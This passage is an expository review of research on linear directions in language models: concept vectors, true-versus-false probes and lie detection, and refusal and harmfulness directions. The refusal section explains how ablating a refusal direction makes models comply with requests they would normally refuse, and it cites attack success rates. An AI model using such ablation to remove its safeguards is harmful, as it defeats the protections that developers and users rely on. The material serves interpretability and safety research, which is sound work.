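Yet a model can represent the idea of an opposite even if pairs of opposites don't share a common offset. In *Analogical Reasoning Inside Large Language Models*, Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2025) gave Llama 3.1 models prompts with several worked examples of a task, such as finding antonyms, translating words or naming a category. Each task came in three formats: open questions, open questions with a change of language, and multiple choice. They looked for attention heads whose outputs were similar for prompts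 about the same concept, whatever the format, and summed the outputs of the best three to make a "concept vector".

For antonyms and categories, the concept vectors had an average similarity of about 0.8 between languages and 0.7 between open and multiple-choice questions. Vectors for the same concept were more similar than vectors for different concepts. An older kind of vector, taken from the attention heads with the most influence on the answer, grouped all the multiple-choice prompts together regardless of concept. The antonym vector thus represents the task of giving an antonym rather than the difference between "hot" and "cold", so it need not reverse when the words swap places.

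The concept vectors were sometimes correct when the model's answer was wrong, so here too, decoding a concept doesn't guarantee that the model will answer correctly. The vectors did have some causal effect. When a prompt mixed examples of antonyms and translations, adding an antonym vector made the model more likely to answer with an antonym, and vectors from French or multiple-choice prompts did so too. But the researchers had to multiply the vectors by ten, and the effect was much weaker without examples in the prompt.

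For "previous" and "next", Opiełka and colleagues found no such invariant vector. Some of their prompts used familiar lists, such as the days of the week, while others asked for the item before or after a marker in an arbitrary row of letters or words. The activations grouped by the familiar list or by whether the items were letters or words, not by a general idea of order. They link this to language models' difficulty in generalising such tasks. Contrasts drawn only from days, months and numbers could easily miss the lack of an invariant vector, because they all come from familiar lists.

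## True and false statements

Several groups have reported a direction that separates true statements from false ones, but others have since found kinds of statements on which it fails. The earliest work compared two answers to the same question. Later studies found a second dimension when they examined negated sentences, and found that counting and arithmetic problems require separate directions.

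### Two answers to the same question

In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2023), Burns, Ye, Klein and Steinhardt tried to find truth in a model's activations without labels. They gave the model two versions of each question, such as "Is grass green? Yes" and "Is grass green? No", exactly one of which must be right. Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), trains a linear probe to give the two versions probabilities that add up to one and are not close to one half.

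They also tried a simpler method, which classifies by the leading component of the contrasts between the "yes" and "no" versions. Its mean accuracy was 69.2%, compared with 71.2% for CCS. CCS learned its threshold from the data, while the simpler method always used zero, which may explain part of this small gap. Most of the accuracy therefore seems to come from the paired questions, not from CCS's training objective.

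The simpler method depends on a step before the subtraction. We can write the contrast for question $i$ as

$$w + s_i t$$

where $w$ is the difference between the words "yes" and "no", $t$ is the difference between a right and a wrong answer, and $s_i$ is +1 if "yes" is right and −1 if "no" is right. If $w$ has length 3, $t$ has length 1 and the two are at right angles, 90% of the contrasts' squared length lies along $w$. The leading component would then only detect which word came last. Burns and colleagues avoid this by subtracting the mean "yes" activation from all the "yes" versions and the mean "no" activation from all the "no" versions. They also divide each group by its standard deviations.

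Subtracting the two means has the same effect on the contrasts as centring them. Centring can remove a concept if every contrast is taken in the same order, such as true minus false. Here the contrasts are "yes" minus "no", and "yes" is right only about half the time, so the average contrast is close to $w$ and removing it leaves $t$. If "yes" were right for 90% of the questions, the average would be $w + 0.8t$, and centring would remove 64% of the squared length that comes from truth.

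Belrose and others at EleutherAI explained why the leading component performs so much like CCS. Let $a$ be the score of a "yes" version along some direction and $b$ the score of the matching "no" version. The variance of their difference is

$$\text{Var}(a-b) = \underbrace{E[a^2] + E[b^2]}_{\text{confidence}} \; \underbrace{-\,2E[ab]}_{\text{consistency}} \; - \; (E[a]-E[b])^2$$

Removing the two means makes the last term zero. The first term is large when scores are far from zero, and the second is large when the two versions have opposite scores. CCS rewards roughly these two things, so PCA optimises a similar objective when it chooses the direction with the most variance.

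### When the leading component misses truth

The confidence part also favors directions that vary widely for reasons other than truth. Suppose the topic of a question produces a variance of 20 in each version, with a correlation of 0.8 between the two. The topic then adds 20 + 20 − 32 = 8 to the variance of the differences. If truth has a variance of 1 in each version and a correlation of −1, it adds 1 + 1 + 2 = 4. The leading component would follow the topic, even though the topic's values are highly correlated between the two versions.

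Schouten and Bloem (2025), in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, found failures like this in Llama-2-7b. At the answer word itself, the leading component did about as well as CCS on most of their nine datasets. At the full stop after the answer, it was close to chance on three of them:

| Dataset | CCS (median of 30 runs) | Leading component | Best of the first five components | Consistency only |
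|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 92% | 56% | 94% (fourth) | 93% |
| Cities | 98% | 51% | 97% (second) | 99% |
| Amazon reviews | 93% | 53% | 92% (second) | 93% |

Truth was easy to decode from the representations in all three cases, but something else varied more between the two versions. It would therefore have been misleading if the leading component had explained a high share of the variance.

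The last column shows their alternative, which keeps only the consistency part. Let the rows of $X_+$ and $X_-$ be the centred activations for the two versions. Schouten and Bloem solve

$$-(X_+^\top X_- + X_-^\top X_+)\,v = \nu v$$

For a unit direction $v$, the eigenvalue $\nu$ equals $-2\sum_i a_i b_i$, the consistency term summed over all pairs. In the invented example, truth has a positive eigenvalue and the topic has a large negative one, so the top eigenvector is truth. This is called a contrastive eigenproblem. A second version divides by the total variance along each direction and gives similar accuracy.

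The eigenvalues also indicate whether a dataset isolates one feature. If the two versions of each prompt differ in only one respect, one eigenvalue should be much larger than the rest, as it is for the Amazon reviews. Several large eigenvalues suggest that the versions differ in several ways. The eigenvalues were most spread out for the datasets on which CCS results varied from run to run.

One of those datasets was COPA, which asks for the more likely cause or effect of an event. Two of its eigenvalues stood out. The top eigenvector predicted the right answer only 53% of the time. Schouten and Bloem looked at the prompts with the most extreme scores and found that this eigenvector separated pleasant events from unpleasant ones, with "His guests went hungry" at one end and "His guests were gracious" at the other. The second eigenvector was right 70% of the time, slightly better than the best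 of 30 CCS runs.

This test can reveal a second feature only if that feature varies separately from the first. If the right answer in COPA were always the pleasant one, sentiment and truth would give a single large eigenvalue, and the spectrum would not show that the two were confounded in the dataset. Labels were also needed to tell which of the two eigenvectors corresponded to truth.

### Affirmative and negated statements

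A probe trained on statements such as "The city of Bhopal is in India" can fail on "The city of Bhopal is not in India". Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, explained this failure with two directions. They collected true and false statements on six topics, including cities, chemical symbols and Spanish translations, and made a negated version of each by inserting "not". They then modelled the activation at the end of a statement as

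$$\mu + \tau\, t_G + \tau p\, t_P$$

Here $\mu$ is the average for the topic and polarity (affirmative or negated), $\tau$ is +1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and $p$ is +1 for affirmative statements and −1 for negated ones. The vector $t_G$ is a general truth direction, while $t_P$ points towards the true statements if they are affirmative but towards the false ones if they are negated.

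In this model, the true-minus-false contrast is $2(t_G + t_P)$ for affirmative statements and $2(t_G - t_P)$ for negated ones. Hundreds of contrasts from affirmative statements on many topics would therefore give a variance share of 100%, because every contrast would be the same mixture of $t_G$ and $t_P$. The same is true of negated statements alone, so the second dimension appears only when the set includes both kinds.

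Even then, the share alone doesn't show which direction is dominant. For two contrasts with cosine $c$, the share is $(1+|c|)/2$. The table assumes that $t_G$ and $t_P$ are at right angles:

| Angle between the two contrasts | Length of $t_P$ relative to $t_G$ | Variance share | Common direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 0 | 100% | $t_G$ |
| 60° | 0.58 | 75% | $t_G$ |
| 90° | 1 | 50% | Any line in the plane |
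| 120° | 1.73 | 75% | $t_P$ |
| 180° | $t_G$ is zero | 100% | $t_P$ |

A share of 75% could therefore come from a direction that works for both kinds of statement or from one that reverses true and false for every negated statement. The mean pairwise cosine distinguishes the two cases because it keeps the sign. With equal numbers of affirmative and negated statements, the average contrast is $2t_G$ in every row except the last, where it is zero.

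Bürger and colleagues used PCA on average activations to estimate the dimensions in LLaMA3-8B. For each topic, they subtracted the topic's average activation, then averaged the true and false statements separately. With equal numbers of each, the two averages are exact opposites, so the PCA is equivalent to an uncentred decomposition of the raw contrasts, as with the pairs of gendered words. The first component explained about 60% of the variance for the six affirmative topics. The lowest possible value for six contrasts is 17%.

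This is good evidence for a common direction, but the contrasts are far from parallel. If they all had the same length and the same pairwise cosine, a share of 60% would imply a cosine of about 0.52, or an angle of nearly 60 degrees between topics. Some of this difference comes from topic-specific features. When Bürger and colleagues removed $t_G$ and $t_P$ from the training activations, they still found a direction that separated true from false statements about cities, but it didn't work on other topics.

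Adding negated statements gave two large components, which together explained just over 60% of the variance. The first had a cosine of 0.98 with $t_G$, and the second had a cosine of 0.97 with $t_P$. Adding statements joined by "and" or "or" and statements translated into German did not produce a third large component. The two components explained only about 10% of the variance in the original activations, before averaging.

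Vicidomini (2026), an independent researcher, found the opposite order in *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, which studies models with fewer than four billion parameters. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the affirmative and negated contrasts had a cosine of −0.415, which gives a variance share of 71%. According to the table, the common direction should then be $t_P$. At the next layer, Vicidomini decomposed a mixture of affirmative and negated pairs without labeling which were which. Consistent with this, the leading component had a cosine of 0.959 with $t_P$ and 0.157 with $t_G$.

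He also measured how this affects a classifier. The area under the ROC curve (AUC) is the probability that a randomly chosen true statement scores higher than a randomly chosen false one. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and the AUC is 0 if every false statement scores higher than every true one. A direction computed from affirmative statements had an AUC of 0.981 on new affirmative facts and 0.079 on negated ones. The general direction had an AUC of 0.954 on the negated facts.

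### How the two directions change with depth

The relative size of $t_G$ and $t_P$ depends on the layer. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, measured both in all 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B. At layer 7, $t_P$ explained about 38% of the truth-related variance and $t_G$ about 10%. At layer 12, the layer that Bürger and colleagues used, each explained about 33%. By layer 16, $t_G$ explained more than $t_P$, whose share was shrinking.

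If the directions are at right angles, these figures imply an angle of about 126 degrees between the affirmative and negated contrasts at layer 7, and 90 degrees at layer 12. For the same sentences, the share of variance along $t_P$ would then be 79% at layer 7 and 50% at layer 12. In later layers, the share would rise again, but along $t_G$. Consistent with this, a probe trained on affirmative statements about cities almost always ranked false negated statements above true ones at layers 4–10, but worked well on negated statements from the middle of the model onwards.

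Poulis and colleagues conclude that the two-dimensional structure is a stage in the model's computation, not a universal property of truth. Schouten and Bloem's analysis suggests what that stage might be. They made four statements about each city by naming the right or wrong country and including or omitting "not", then solved a single eigenproblem for all six pairs of statements. The first eigenvector separated true statements from false ones, the second separated statements that name the right country from those that name the wrong one, regardless of "not", and the third separated affirmative statements from negated ones.

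The direction $t_P$ captures that second distinction. "Paris is in France" is true and "Paris is not in France" is false, but $t_P$ puts both on the same side because both contain the right country. One plausible explanation is that the model first represents the association between Paris and France and only later combines it with the "not". In that case, a direction from early layers would detect familiar associations rather than truth.

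Three is also the most eigenvectors this design could reveal if every city followed the same pattern, because four average activations span at most three dimensions once we subtract their overall average. The analysis is therefore better evidence for the interpretation of the directions than for the number of dimensions.

### How far the general direction can be read

Bürger and colleagues trained a detector on affirmative and negated statements about five topics and tested it on a sixth. The detector uses a statement's position along $t_G$ and adjusts its threshold to the statement's polarity. Its accuracy was 93.9%, compared with 94.6% for a logistic regression probe, 92.2% for a difference of means and 84.8% for CCS.

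The methods differed more in a test on lies. Bürger and colleagues gave LLaMA3-8B 26 role-playing scenarios, each with and without an incentive to lie. In one, an estate agent has to sell a house with termites. From 208 responses, they selected 49 clear lies and 55 clearly truthful answers. Without further training, their detector classified 93.8% correctly, compared with 90.5% for the difference of means, 79% for logistic regression and 73% for CCS.

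Success on such different text supports the decoding claim better than success on another list of facts would. But the test excluded the ambiguous half of the responses, and the lies tended to follow prompts with an incentive to lie. A direction that tracked the incentive or the bad news in the prompt could therefore also have scored well. Comparing lies and truthful answers to the same prompt would help separate these explanations.

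Vicidomini asked how much a single direction misses. He used pairs of affirmative sentences that differ in one word, such as "The Sun is a star." and "The Sun is a planet.", and took the leading component of their uncentred differences as the axis. For comparison, he trained a logistic regression probe on the full activations. The AUCs on new pairs, again for Qwen2.5-1.5B, were:

| Statements | Single axis | Full probe |
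|---|---|---|
| 45 pairs of well-known facts | 0.938 | 0.989 |
| 250 pairs from CounterFact, a set of factual statements | 0.792 | 0.854 |
| 250 pairs from CounterFact and a test of common misconceptions | 0.638 | 0.841 |

The model completed only 32% of a sample of CounterFact facts correctly, so weaker knowledge probably explains much of the drop from the first row to the second. It explains the third row less well, because the full probe does nearly as well there as on CounterFact alone, which shows that the information is still available even though a single axis no longer captures it. The two sources also differ in format, so the gap may partly reflect how the sentences are written.

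To check that these results were better than chance, Vicidomini randomly swapped the "true" and "false" labels within pairs and repeated the whole procedure, including choosing the best layer. For the well-known facts, the average AUC with swapped labels was 0.588, and none of the 200 repetitions reached 0.938. The average is above 0.5 because picking the best of 29 layers inflates the result. Since swapping labels leaves the uncentred axis unchanged, this test shows that true statements consistently lie at the same end of the axis. It doesn't test whether the contrasts have a higher variance share than unrelated contrasts.

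The result also depends on whether the sentences end with a full stop. Without one, the last token is the answer itself, so the contrast includes the difference between "star" and "planet" as words. When Vicidomini left out the full stop, the average gap in AUC between the full probe and the single axis fell from 0.094 to 0.016 across six models. This made truth look almost one-dimensional, but he attributes the change to the answer words rather than to anything the models had computed.

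### Different kinds of fact

Vicidomini also computed a separate axis for each of 33 relations in CounterFact, such as a person's native language or a product's manufacturer. He found the eigenvalues of the matrix of cosines between the axes, the same matrix that determines the variance share. In the 14 models he tested, the largest eigenvalue was between about 3 and 12 times the second largest, so the axes tend to share a line.

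The relations' axes don't all share an orientation, however. If the product of the three cosines among three axes is negative, flipping axes cannot make all three cosines positive. This happened for 2% to 31% of triples, depending on the model, whereas unrelated axes would give about 50%. Noise probably explains some of these conflicts. The model with the most conflicts, OLMo-2-1B, had a readable axis for only 13 of the 33 relations.

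Noise can't explain all the differences between relations, because relations with similar axes in one model tend to have similar axes in others. The correlation between models was positive for all 91 pairs and averaged 0.798 after correction for unreliable axes. In an early layer, the average was close to zero, so the wording alone doesn't seem to explain the pattern.

When relations differ, one of them can determine the common direction for the whole set. In an earlier run with eight relations and no full stop, the pooled axis for Qwen had a cosine of 0.99 with the axis for one relation, the continent a place belongs to. That relation's axis also pointed against those for languages. According to Vicidomini, the relation with the largest and most consistent contrasts determines the pooled axis. Scaling every contrast to unit length would remove the effect of size but not of consistency.

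In the same data, all 528 cosines between the 33 axes were exactly 1 before the first layer, but this agreement is meaningless. At that point, the activation at the last token is the vector for a full stop, which is the same in both sentences, so every contrast is zero. The decomposition has no direction to find, and the software presumably returned the same default vector each time. Checking the lengths of contrasts before interpreting their cosines would reveal this problem.

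All these studies treat falsehood as the opposite of truth. *The Trilemma of Truth* (Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad, 2025) questions this and reports, using probes with more than two classes, that the signals for true and false are not always exact opposites. A true-minus-false contrast can't detect this. Suppose true statements, false statements, and statements that are neither have average activations $T$, $F$, and $N$. If truth and falsehood are opposites, $T - N$ and $F - N$ have a cosine of −1. If the three averages are orthogonal and equally long, the cosine is +0.5, because both differences subtract $N$. In both cases, $T - F$ could still be identical for every topic, giving a variance share of 100%.

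A monitor that places statements on a line from false to true will also score opinions, fiction and statements about things the model has never encountered, and those scores may not be near the middle.

### Counting, arithmetic and instructions

Poulis and colleagues tested statements that require more than recalling a fact. Some ask the model to count, as in "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by a list of five. Others are sums with one, two or three operations. They trained a probe for each task at each layer, tested it on the other tasks, and measured how much of the variance in each task's activations lay along its own probe at layer 25:

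| Statement | Share of activation variance |
|---|---|
| One fact about a city | 17.0% |
| One negated fact | 13.6% |
| Two facts joined by "and" | 29.3% |
| A count over two cities | 3.3% |
| A count over five cities | 1.1% |
| Arithmetic with one operation | 1.0% |
| Arithmetic with three operations | 0.5% |

These are shares of the variance between individual activations, not between contrasts. That variance includes differences in topic, wording and numbers, so the shares would be small even if every true-minus-false contrast were parallel. The share for one-operation arithmetic is about 1%, roughly 40 times that of an average direction in this model (0.024%). True and false one-operation sums were still clearly separable, so a direction with 1% of the variance can be enough for decoding.

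The probe for single facts worked well on negated facts and on pairs of facts joined by "and". It also worked on counts over two cities, perhaps because checking both cities doesn't require counting. It did much worse on longer lists. A probe trained on two-city counts had an AUC of only 0.57 on five-city counts, while a probe trained on five-city counts reached 0.82. The activations therefore contained information about truth that the two-city probe couldn't detect.

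The arithmetic results are harder to interpret. A probe trained on sums with two operations had an AUC below 0.65 on sums with three, but under one of the prompts, a probe trained on three-operation sums reached only 0.59 on new ones. If the model can't work out the answer, there may be no truth signal to detect. Poulis and colleagues didn't compare the probes with the model's own answers, so their results don't show whether the signal was missing or lay along a different direction. The longer lists and sums also have more words or symbols, so length may contribute to the failures.

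Conversely, a probe trained on one-operation sums had an average AUC of 0.96 on the three simplest kinds of factual statement, so arithmetic and factual truth overlap somewhat. Poulis and colleagues also cite a 2024 study by Junteng Liu and others, in which probes trained on one task failed on other tasks but generalised better after training on more than 40 datasets. A wider range of training statements may cancel features specific to each task, just as combining affirmative and negated statements cancels $t_P$.

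The prompt can change the direction even when the statement stays the same. Poulis and colleagues put "Is the following correct?" before each statement and "Answer:" after it. For simple facts, the resulting probes were almost at right angles to those from the statements alone. Different wordings of the question gave similar directions.

Most of this change seems to depend on the word "Answer". With the question but no "Answer", the probes stayed close to the originals. With an irrelevant opening sentence and "Answer:", they again had low cosines with the originals, though not as low as with the question and "Answer:" together. A truth direction may therefore depend on whether the model is about to give an answer. If some contrasts in a set came from bare statements and others from questions, their variance share could be low for this reason alone.

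### Directions that change the answer

None of the results so far tests the causal claim. The interventions in Vicidomini's study changed how well truth could be read in later layers, but he didn't measure their effect on the model's answers. Bürger and colleagues left interventions to future work.

Yu, Bulusu and colleagues (2025) ran a more direct test in *From Directions to Cones*. They asked five models whether simple statements were true, allowing only "Yes" or "No" as an answer. They used gradient descent, rather than computing contrasts, to find directions that would make a model answer "Yes" to a false statement when added and "No" to a true one when ablated. Neither intervention was supposed to change the model's responses to unrelated instructions.

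They looked for sets of up to five such directions at right angles to each other. All the combinations of these directions with non-negative weights form a cone, a structure that other researchers had already found for refusal. Yu and colleagues drew 64 random combinations from each cone and measured how often ablating them turned a correct answer into a wrong one:

| Model | 1 direction | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
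|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 100% | 100% | 98.6% | 91.2% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 98.6% | 45.1% | 67.2% | 78.9% | 65.3% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 100% | 100% | 100% | 98.6% | 97.3% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 100% | 100% | 53.7% | 43.1% | 27.1% |

In the larger models, nearly every combination worked. Five directions at right angles have a variance share of 20%, the lowest possible for five vectors, so directions with a low variance share can still have a causal effect. Finding one direction that works also doesn't rule out others.

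It is less clear that these directions represent truth. They were trained to make the model answer "Yes" when added and "No" when ablated, and a direction that only controls the choice between "Yes" and "No" would do both. The statements were all affirmative sentences about cities, chemical symbols and animals, so they can't separate $t_G$ from $t_P$. A stronger test would be to instruct the model to answer "No" to true statements and "Yes" to false ones. Ablating a truth direction should then change "No" to "Yes" for true statements, whereas ablating a direction for saying "Yes" should not.

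### Which claims hold for truth

Contrasts between true and false statements share a single direction only loosely. For affirmative statements, contrasts from different topics partly align, but typical angles between them seem to be large. Contrasts for negated statements can point more against the shared direction than along it. A high variance share for truth therefore needs to be reported with the layer, polarity and prompt.

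The decoding claim has the best support. In the middle layers of models with a few billion parameters, a direction computed from both affirmative and negated statements can separate true from false short sentences about facts the model has learned. It also works on new topics, simple combinations of facts and German translations, and there is some evidence that it works on lies in conversation. It doesn't work reliably on statements that require counting or keeping track of intermediate results.

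The evidence for the causal claim comes from "Yes" and "No" answers to short affirmative statements, and it hasn't ruled out that the direction represents the answer words themselves. Anyone who wants to make a model more truthful by steering it would need to show an effect when the correct answer isn't "Yes".

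## Refusal and harmful content

Developers train chat models to refuse some requests, such as those for help with a crime. In 2024, Arditi and others argued in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* that one direction in a model's activations controls whether it refuses. Research on refusal began with behaviour, whereas research on truth has produced more evidence about geometry and decoding than about behaviour. Later work compared contrasts for different kinds of refusal and found only moderate agreement between them. Adding any of these contrasts can still make a model refuse almost everything, while removing one often changes little.

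### One broad contrast

Arditi and others collected harmful and harmless instructions, averaged a model's activations over each group, and subtracted the harmless average from the harmful one to get a direction. Ablating this direction made models answer requests they would normally refuse, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues note in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) that ablation had little effect on most benchmarks, apart from one about common misconceptions.

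"A single direction" can mean that an effective direction exists, or that there is only one. The interventions are good evidence that one exists. They provide little evidence about whether it is the only one, because Arditi and others used one broad contrast, and one direction always accounts for 100% of the variance in a single contrast.

This broad contrast also mixes two differences, since the harmful instructions are both more harmful and more likely to make the model refuse. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, separated the two in Gemma-2-9B-IT, an open model from Google. Because models sometimes refuse harmless requests and answer harmful ones, they could compare refused and answered requests while holding harmfulness constant. The contrast between refused and answered harmless requests had a cosine of only about 0.10 with the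 broad contrast. Noise can't explain this, because repeated estimates of the same contrast had much higher cosines with each other, 0.77 for one contrast and 0.92 for the other. Both contrasts also subtract the answered harmless requests, which should have raised the cosine between them. The contrast between refused and answered harmful requests was closer to the broad one, with a cosine of 0.47.

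The broad contrast therefore seems to represent harmfulness more than refusal in general. This fits its effect on behaviour, since a model that treats a cake recipe as dangerous will refuse to give it. *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (Khindkar and Povarova, 2026) cites related work by Zhao and others, who found harmfulness mainly at the last token of the instruction and refusal at the tokens that follow. Steering along the two directions had different effects.

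### Eleven kinds of refusal

Joad and colleagues computed a separate contrast for each of 11 kinds of refusal. Some involve safety or policy, such as hate speech and unqualified professional advice. Others involve requests that leave out necessary information, have no determinate answer, ask for something the model can't do, or treat the model as a person ("Why did you hit me?"). For each kind, they averaged activations over 32 prompts that a model should decline and subtracted the average over 32 ordinary prompts.

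The paper describes typical cosines as 0.4 to 0.6, with several pairs close to orthogonal, and concludes that the directions are distinct. Its full table of cosines for Gemma has a mean of 0.55. The largest eigenvalue of that table is about 6.7 out of a total of 11, so the first component accounts for 61% of the variance. A second component accounts for another 17% and mainly separates safety refusals from the rest.

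The 61% share is far above both the 9% floor for 11 contrasts and the roughly 10% expected from random vectors in Gemma's 3,584 dimensions, but shared reference prompts could account for much of the difference. Ten of the 11 contrasts subtract ordinary prompts drawn from the same pool in the WildGuardMix dataset. The eleventh uses XSTest, a set of unsafe prompts and similar-looking safe ones, for both sides. If the ten kinds of refusal had nothing in common and were each as distinctive as the ordinary prompts, the shared pool alone would give a share of about 50%.

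The ten contrasts with a shared baseline pool have a mean cosine of 0.59, only modestly higher than the 0.5 expected for unrelated concepts whose vectors are as long as the baseline vector. Even that difference is uncertain, because unrelated concepts would also have a mean of 0.59 if the baseline vector were about 20% longer than theirs, and the lengths can't be determined from the published cosines. Joad and colleagues could test this explanation by recomputing each contrast with a different kind of ordinary prompt as its baseline.

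The choice of dataset may add to the problem. Nine of the contrasts take the declined prompts from CoCoNot or SorryBench but the ordinary prompts from WildGuardMix, so they include any general difference in style between WildGuardMix and the other two datasets. These nine have a mean cosine of 0.62 with each other, compared with 0.47 with the contrast that takes both sides from WildGuardMix and 0.35 with the one from XSTest. A shared difference in style would produce this drop, though differences in content could also explain it.

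A shared reference can't explain the whole pattern, because on its own it would make all the cosines about equal. The seven contrasts about safety and policy, including XSTest, have a mean cosine of 0.71 with each other, and the other four have a mean of 0.64. Cosines between the two groups average 0.42. CoCoNot is split between the groups, with only its safety prompts in the first, so the groups don't simply follow the datasets.

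Sampling noise doesn't explain the low cosines either. When contrasts were computed from repeated samples of 32 prompts per side, those from the same category had mean cosines of 0.96 to 0.99 with each other. These values overstate reliability for the smallest categories, because two samples of 32 from about 50 prompts must overlap, but the values for larger categories are similar.

Topic is another possible nuisance signal. Joad and colleagues labelled the prompts with 18 topics and found that every kind of refusal covered many of them. They also rewrote prompts to keep the topic but invite a different kind of refusal. When they rewrote safety prompts as requests beyond the model's abilities and steered with the new contrast, the number of responses that cited the model's limits rose from 6 to 26 out of 50. The effect was small in three of the other rewrites and absent in two. They compared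 these results with the unsteered model, so the results don't show how much the rewriting changed the effect of the original contrast.

### Adding a direction

Joad and colleagues then added each direction to Gemma's activations and tested the model on 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts. A classifier identified which responses were refusals. At the highest strength, every direction made the model refuse at least 98% of the harmful prompts and 88% of the harmless ones. The researchers conclude that all 11 directions act as a single control on refusal.

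At that strength the model refuses nearly everything, so the directions' effects have little room to differ. Lower strengths are more informative. The table compares over-refusal, the share of harmless prompts refused, with the cosine between each contrast and the common direction, calculated from the published cosines.

| Kind of refusal | Cosine with the common direction | Over-refusal at strength 30 | Over-refusal at strength 60 |
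|---|---|---|---|
| Safety concerns (CoCoNot) | 0.97 | 56% | 96% |
| Crimes | 0.92 | 66% | 100% |
| Hate speech | 0.91 | 65% | 100% |
| Unqualified advice | 0.86 | 82% | 100% |
| Inappropriate topics | 0.84 | 60% | 99% |
| No determinate answer | 0.78 | 40% | 71% |
| Unsupported requests | 0.73 | 38% | 69% |
| General safety (WildGuardMix) | 0.69 | 59% | 99% |
| Model treated as a person | 0.62 | 38% | 66% |
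| Incomplete requests | 0.58 | 38% | 47% |
| Unsafe prompts (XSTest) | 0.56 | 65% | 96% |

The seven safety directions act at a lower strength than the other four. This difference depends more on the group than on closeness to the common direction, since XSTest has the lowest cosine with that direction but still behaves like the other safety contrasts.

The trade-off between refusing harmful prompts and over-refusing harmless ones is much the same across directions. Six directions reach an over-refusal rate of 65–71% at one of the two strengths, and there the model refuses 95–100% of harmful prompts. The directions therefore differ mainly in how much steering they need to reach a similar trade-off. The absolute rates at low strengths are less reliable. The unsteered model refuses half the harmless prompts by construction, but the rates in the table for the weakest steering are only 20–29%,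 and adding a refusal direction should not make a model refuse less.

Steering along different directions also produces different explanations for refusing, which a yes-or-no measure of refusal misses. Joad and colleagues had a language model classify responses to harmful prompts that Gemma already refused. With the direction from prompts that treat the model as a person, every refusal cited the model's own nature or limits. With the direction for incomplete requests, 76% of refusals cited an unclear request, and with the WildGuardMix direction, all cited safety or ethics. The pattern was weaker in Llama, where the first of these directions most often produced refusals on safety grounds.

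### Removing a direction

The effects of ablation were less uniform. In Gemma, removing any one of the 11 directions stopped at most 14% of refusals, and for most directions it stopped fewer than 4%. Removing the direction closest to the common one, with a cosine of 0.97, stopped only 0.4%. Although adding any one of these directions was enough to cause refusals, the model could nearly always refuse without it.

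Other single directions had much larger effects when removed. Removing one from a different selection of WildGuardMix prompts stopped 76% of Gemma's refusals, while removing the direction from the WildGuardMix contrast in the table stopped 2%. The choice of prompts can therefore greatly change the effect even within one dataset, and a high cosine between repeated samples does not show this.

Joad and colleagues also report that a direction from a mixture of all 11 kinds removed 70–87% of refusals, depending on the model, and take this as evidence of a shared core. But in their appendix, these figures come from other selections of prompts, and the mixtures described there removed only 27–46% of refusals on average. The 87% came from a direction from WildGuardMix alone, so it isn't evidence that a mixture is necessary.

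The breakdown by kind of refusal is more informative about whether refusals share a core. In Gemma, removing the broad WildGuardMix direction stopped 96% of safety refusals but only 25% of refusals for missing information or ability. In Qwen-7B-Chat, it stopped 92% and 76%. Both kinds of refusal seem to share much of what this direction controls in Qwen, but not in Gemma.

Joad and colleagues looked for further evidence of a core using sparse autoencoders, which are networks that rewrite an activation as a sum of a few directions, called latents, chosen from thousands. For each of 11 kinds of refusal, they ranked 16,384 latents by how much more often each was active for refused harmful prompts than for answered harmless ones. At the layer used for steering Gemma, 893 of the top 1,000 latents were the same for all 11 kinds. Two random lists of 1,000 would share about 61.

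This overlap may be misleading. In a similar autoencoder used by Khindkar and Povarova, only about 91 latents are active at a time. If fewer than 1,000 are more active for refusals, latents with a difference of zero will fill the rest of each list. A sorting program could well select the same tied latents every time, so the lists would overlap even if the kinds of refusal used different latents. Comparing only latents with a clear difference would avoid this.

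### Fifty-five kinds of harm

Shah, Angeline and colleagues (2025), in *Death by a Thousand Directions*, found much closer agreement for harmful content. For each of 55 subcategories, such as employment scams, data theft and racial hatred, they trained a linear probe to distinguish the activations for 10 harmful questions from those for 10 ordinary instructions. They then decomposed the 55 sets of probe weights. In all but one layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the weights had an effective rank of one at a 95% threshold, meaning that a single direction accounted for at least 95% of their variance.

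If the weight vectors were equally long and equally similar, this would require a cosine of about 0.95 between every pair. All the probes appear to use the same small set of ordinary instructions as a baseline. For 55 unrelated concepts of the same length as the baseline, a common baseline would produce a share of only about 51%. But it is a larger problem than this figure suggests, because all the harmful questions come from one dataset and all the ordinary instructions from another. Any consistent difference in phrasing or length between the two datasets would appear in all 55 probes.

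Several results suggest that the common direction contains more than harmfulness. The probes averaged 90% accuracy on held-out text from the same datasets, but only 65% on harmful prompts and maths problems from elsewhere. The highest-scoring words for weapons in one layer included "Talal", "the" and "Halifax", which also scored near the top for data theft in another layer. When Shah and colleagues grouped the weight vectors automatically, the groups matched the dataset's broader categories no better than chance. The small differences between probes may therefore be mostly noise.

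Shah and colleagues next removed each probe's direction from the activations and trained a new probe on what was left. Mean accuracy fell only from 90% to 87%. The new directions were less closely aligned with one another than the originals, but a single component still accounted for at least 84% of the variance in every layer. They suggest that the representation of each kind of harm is more complex than a single direction.

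A simpler explanation is that a trained probe's direction usually differs from the difference of means, so removing the probe's direction left part of that difference behind. The leftover part would be enough for a new probe to succeed, and it would be similar across subcategories because they all have the same kind of baseline. The second set of directions therefore doesn't have to represent a second aspect of harmfulness.

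In their interventions, too, steering along the dominant direction had a larger effect than removing it. Steering nearly eliminated unsafe responses to 100 harmful prompts. It also reduced the success rate of an automated attack on Llama from 94% to 50%, but the rate on Qwen stayed at 100%. Removing the direction changed the proportion of safe responses only from 89% to 91%, a difference of two prompts. Removing all 55 directions also gave 91%.

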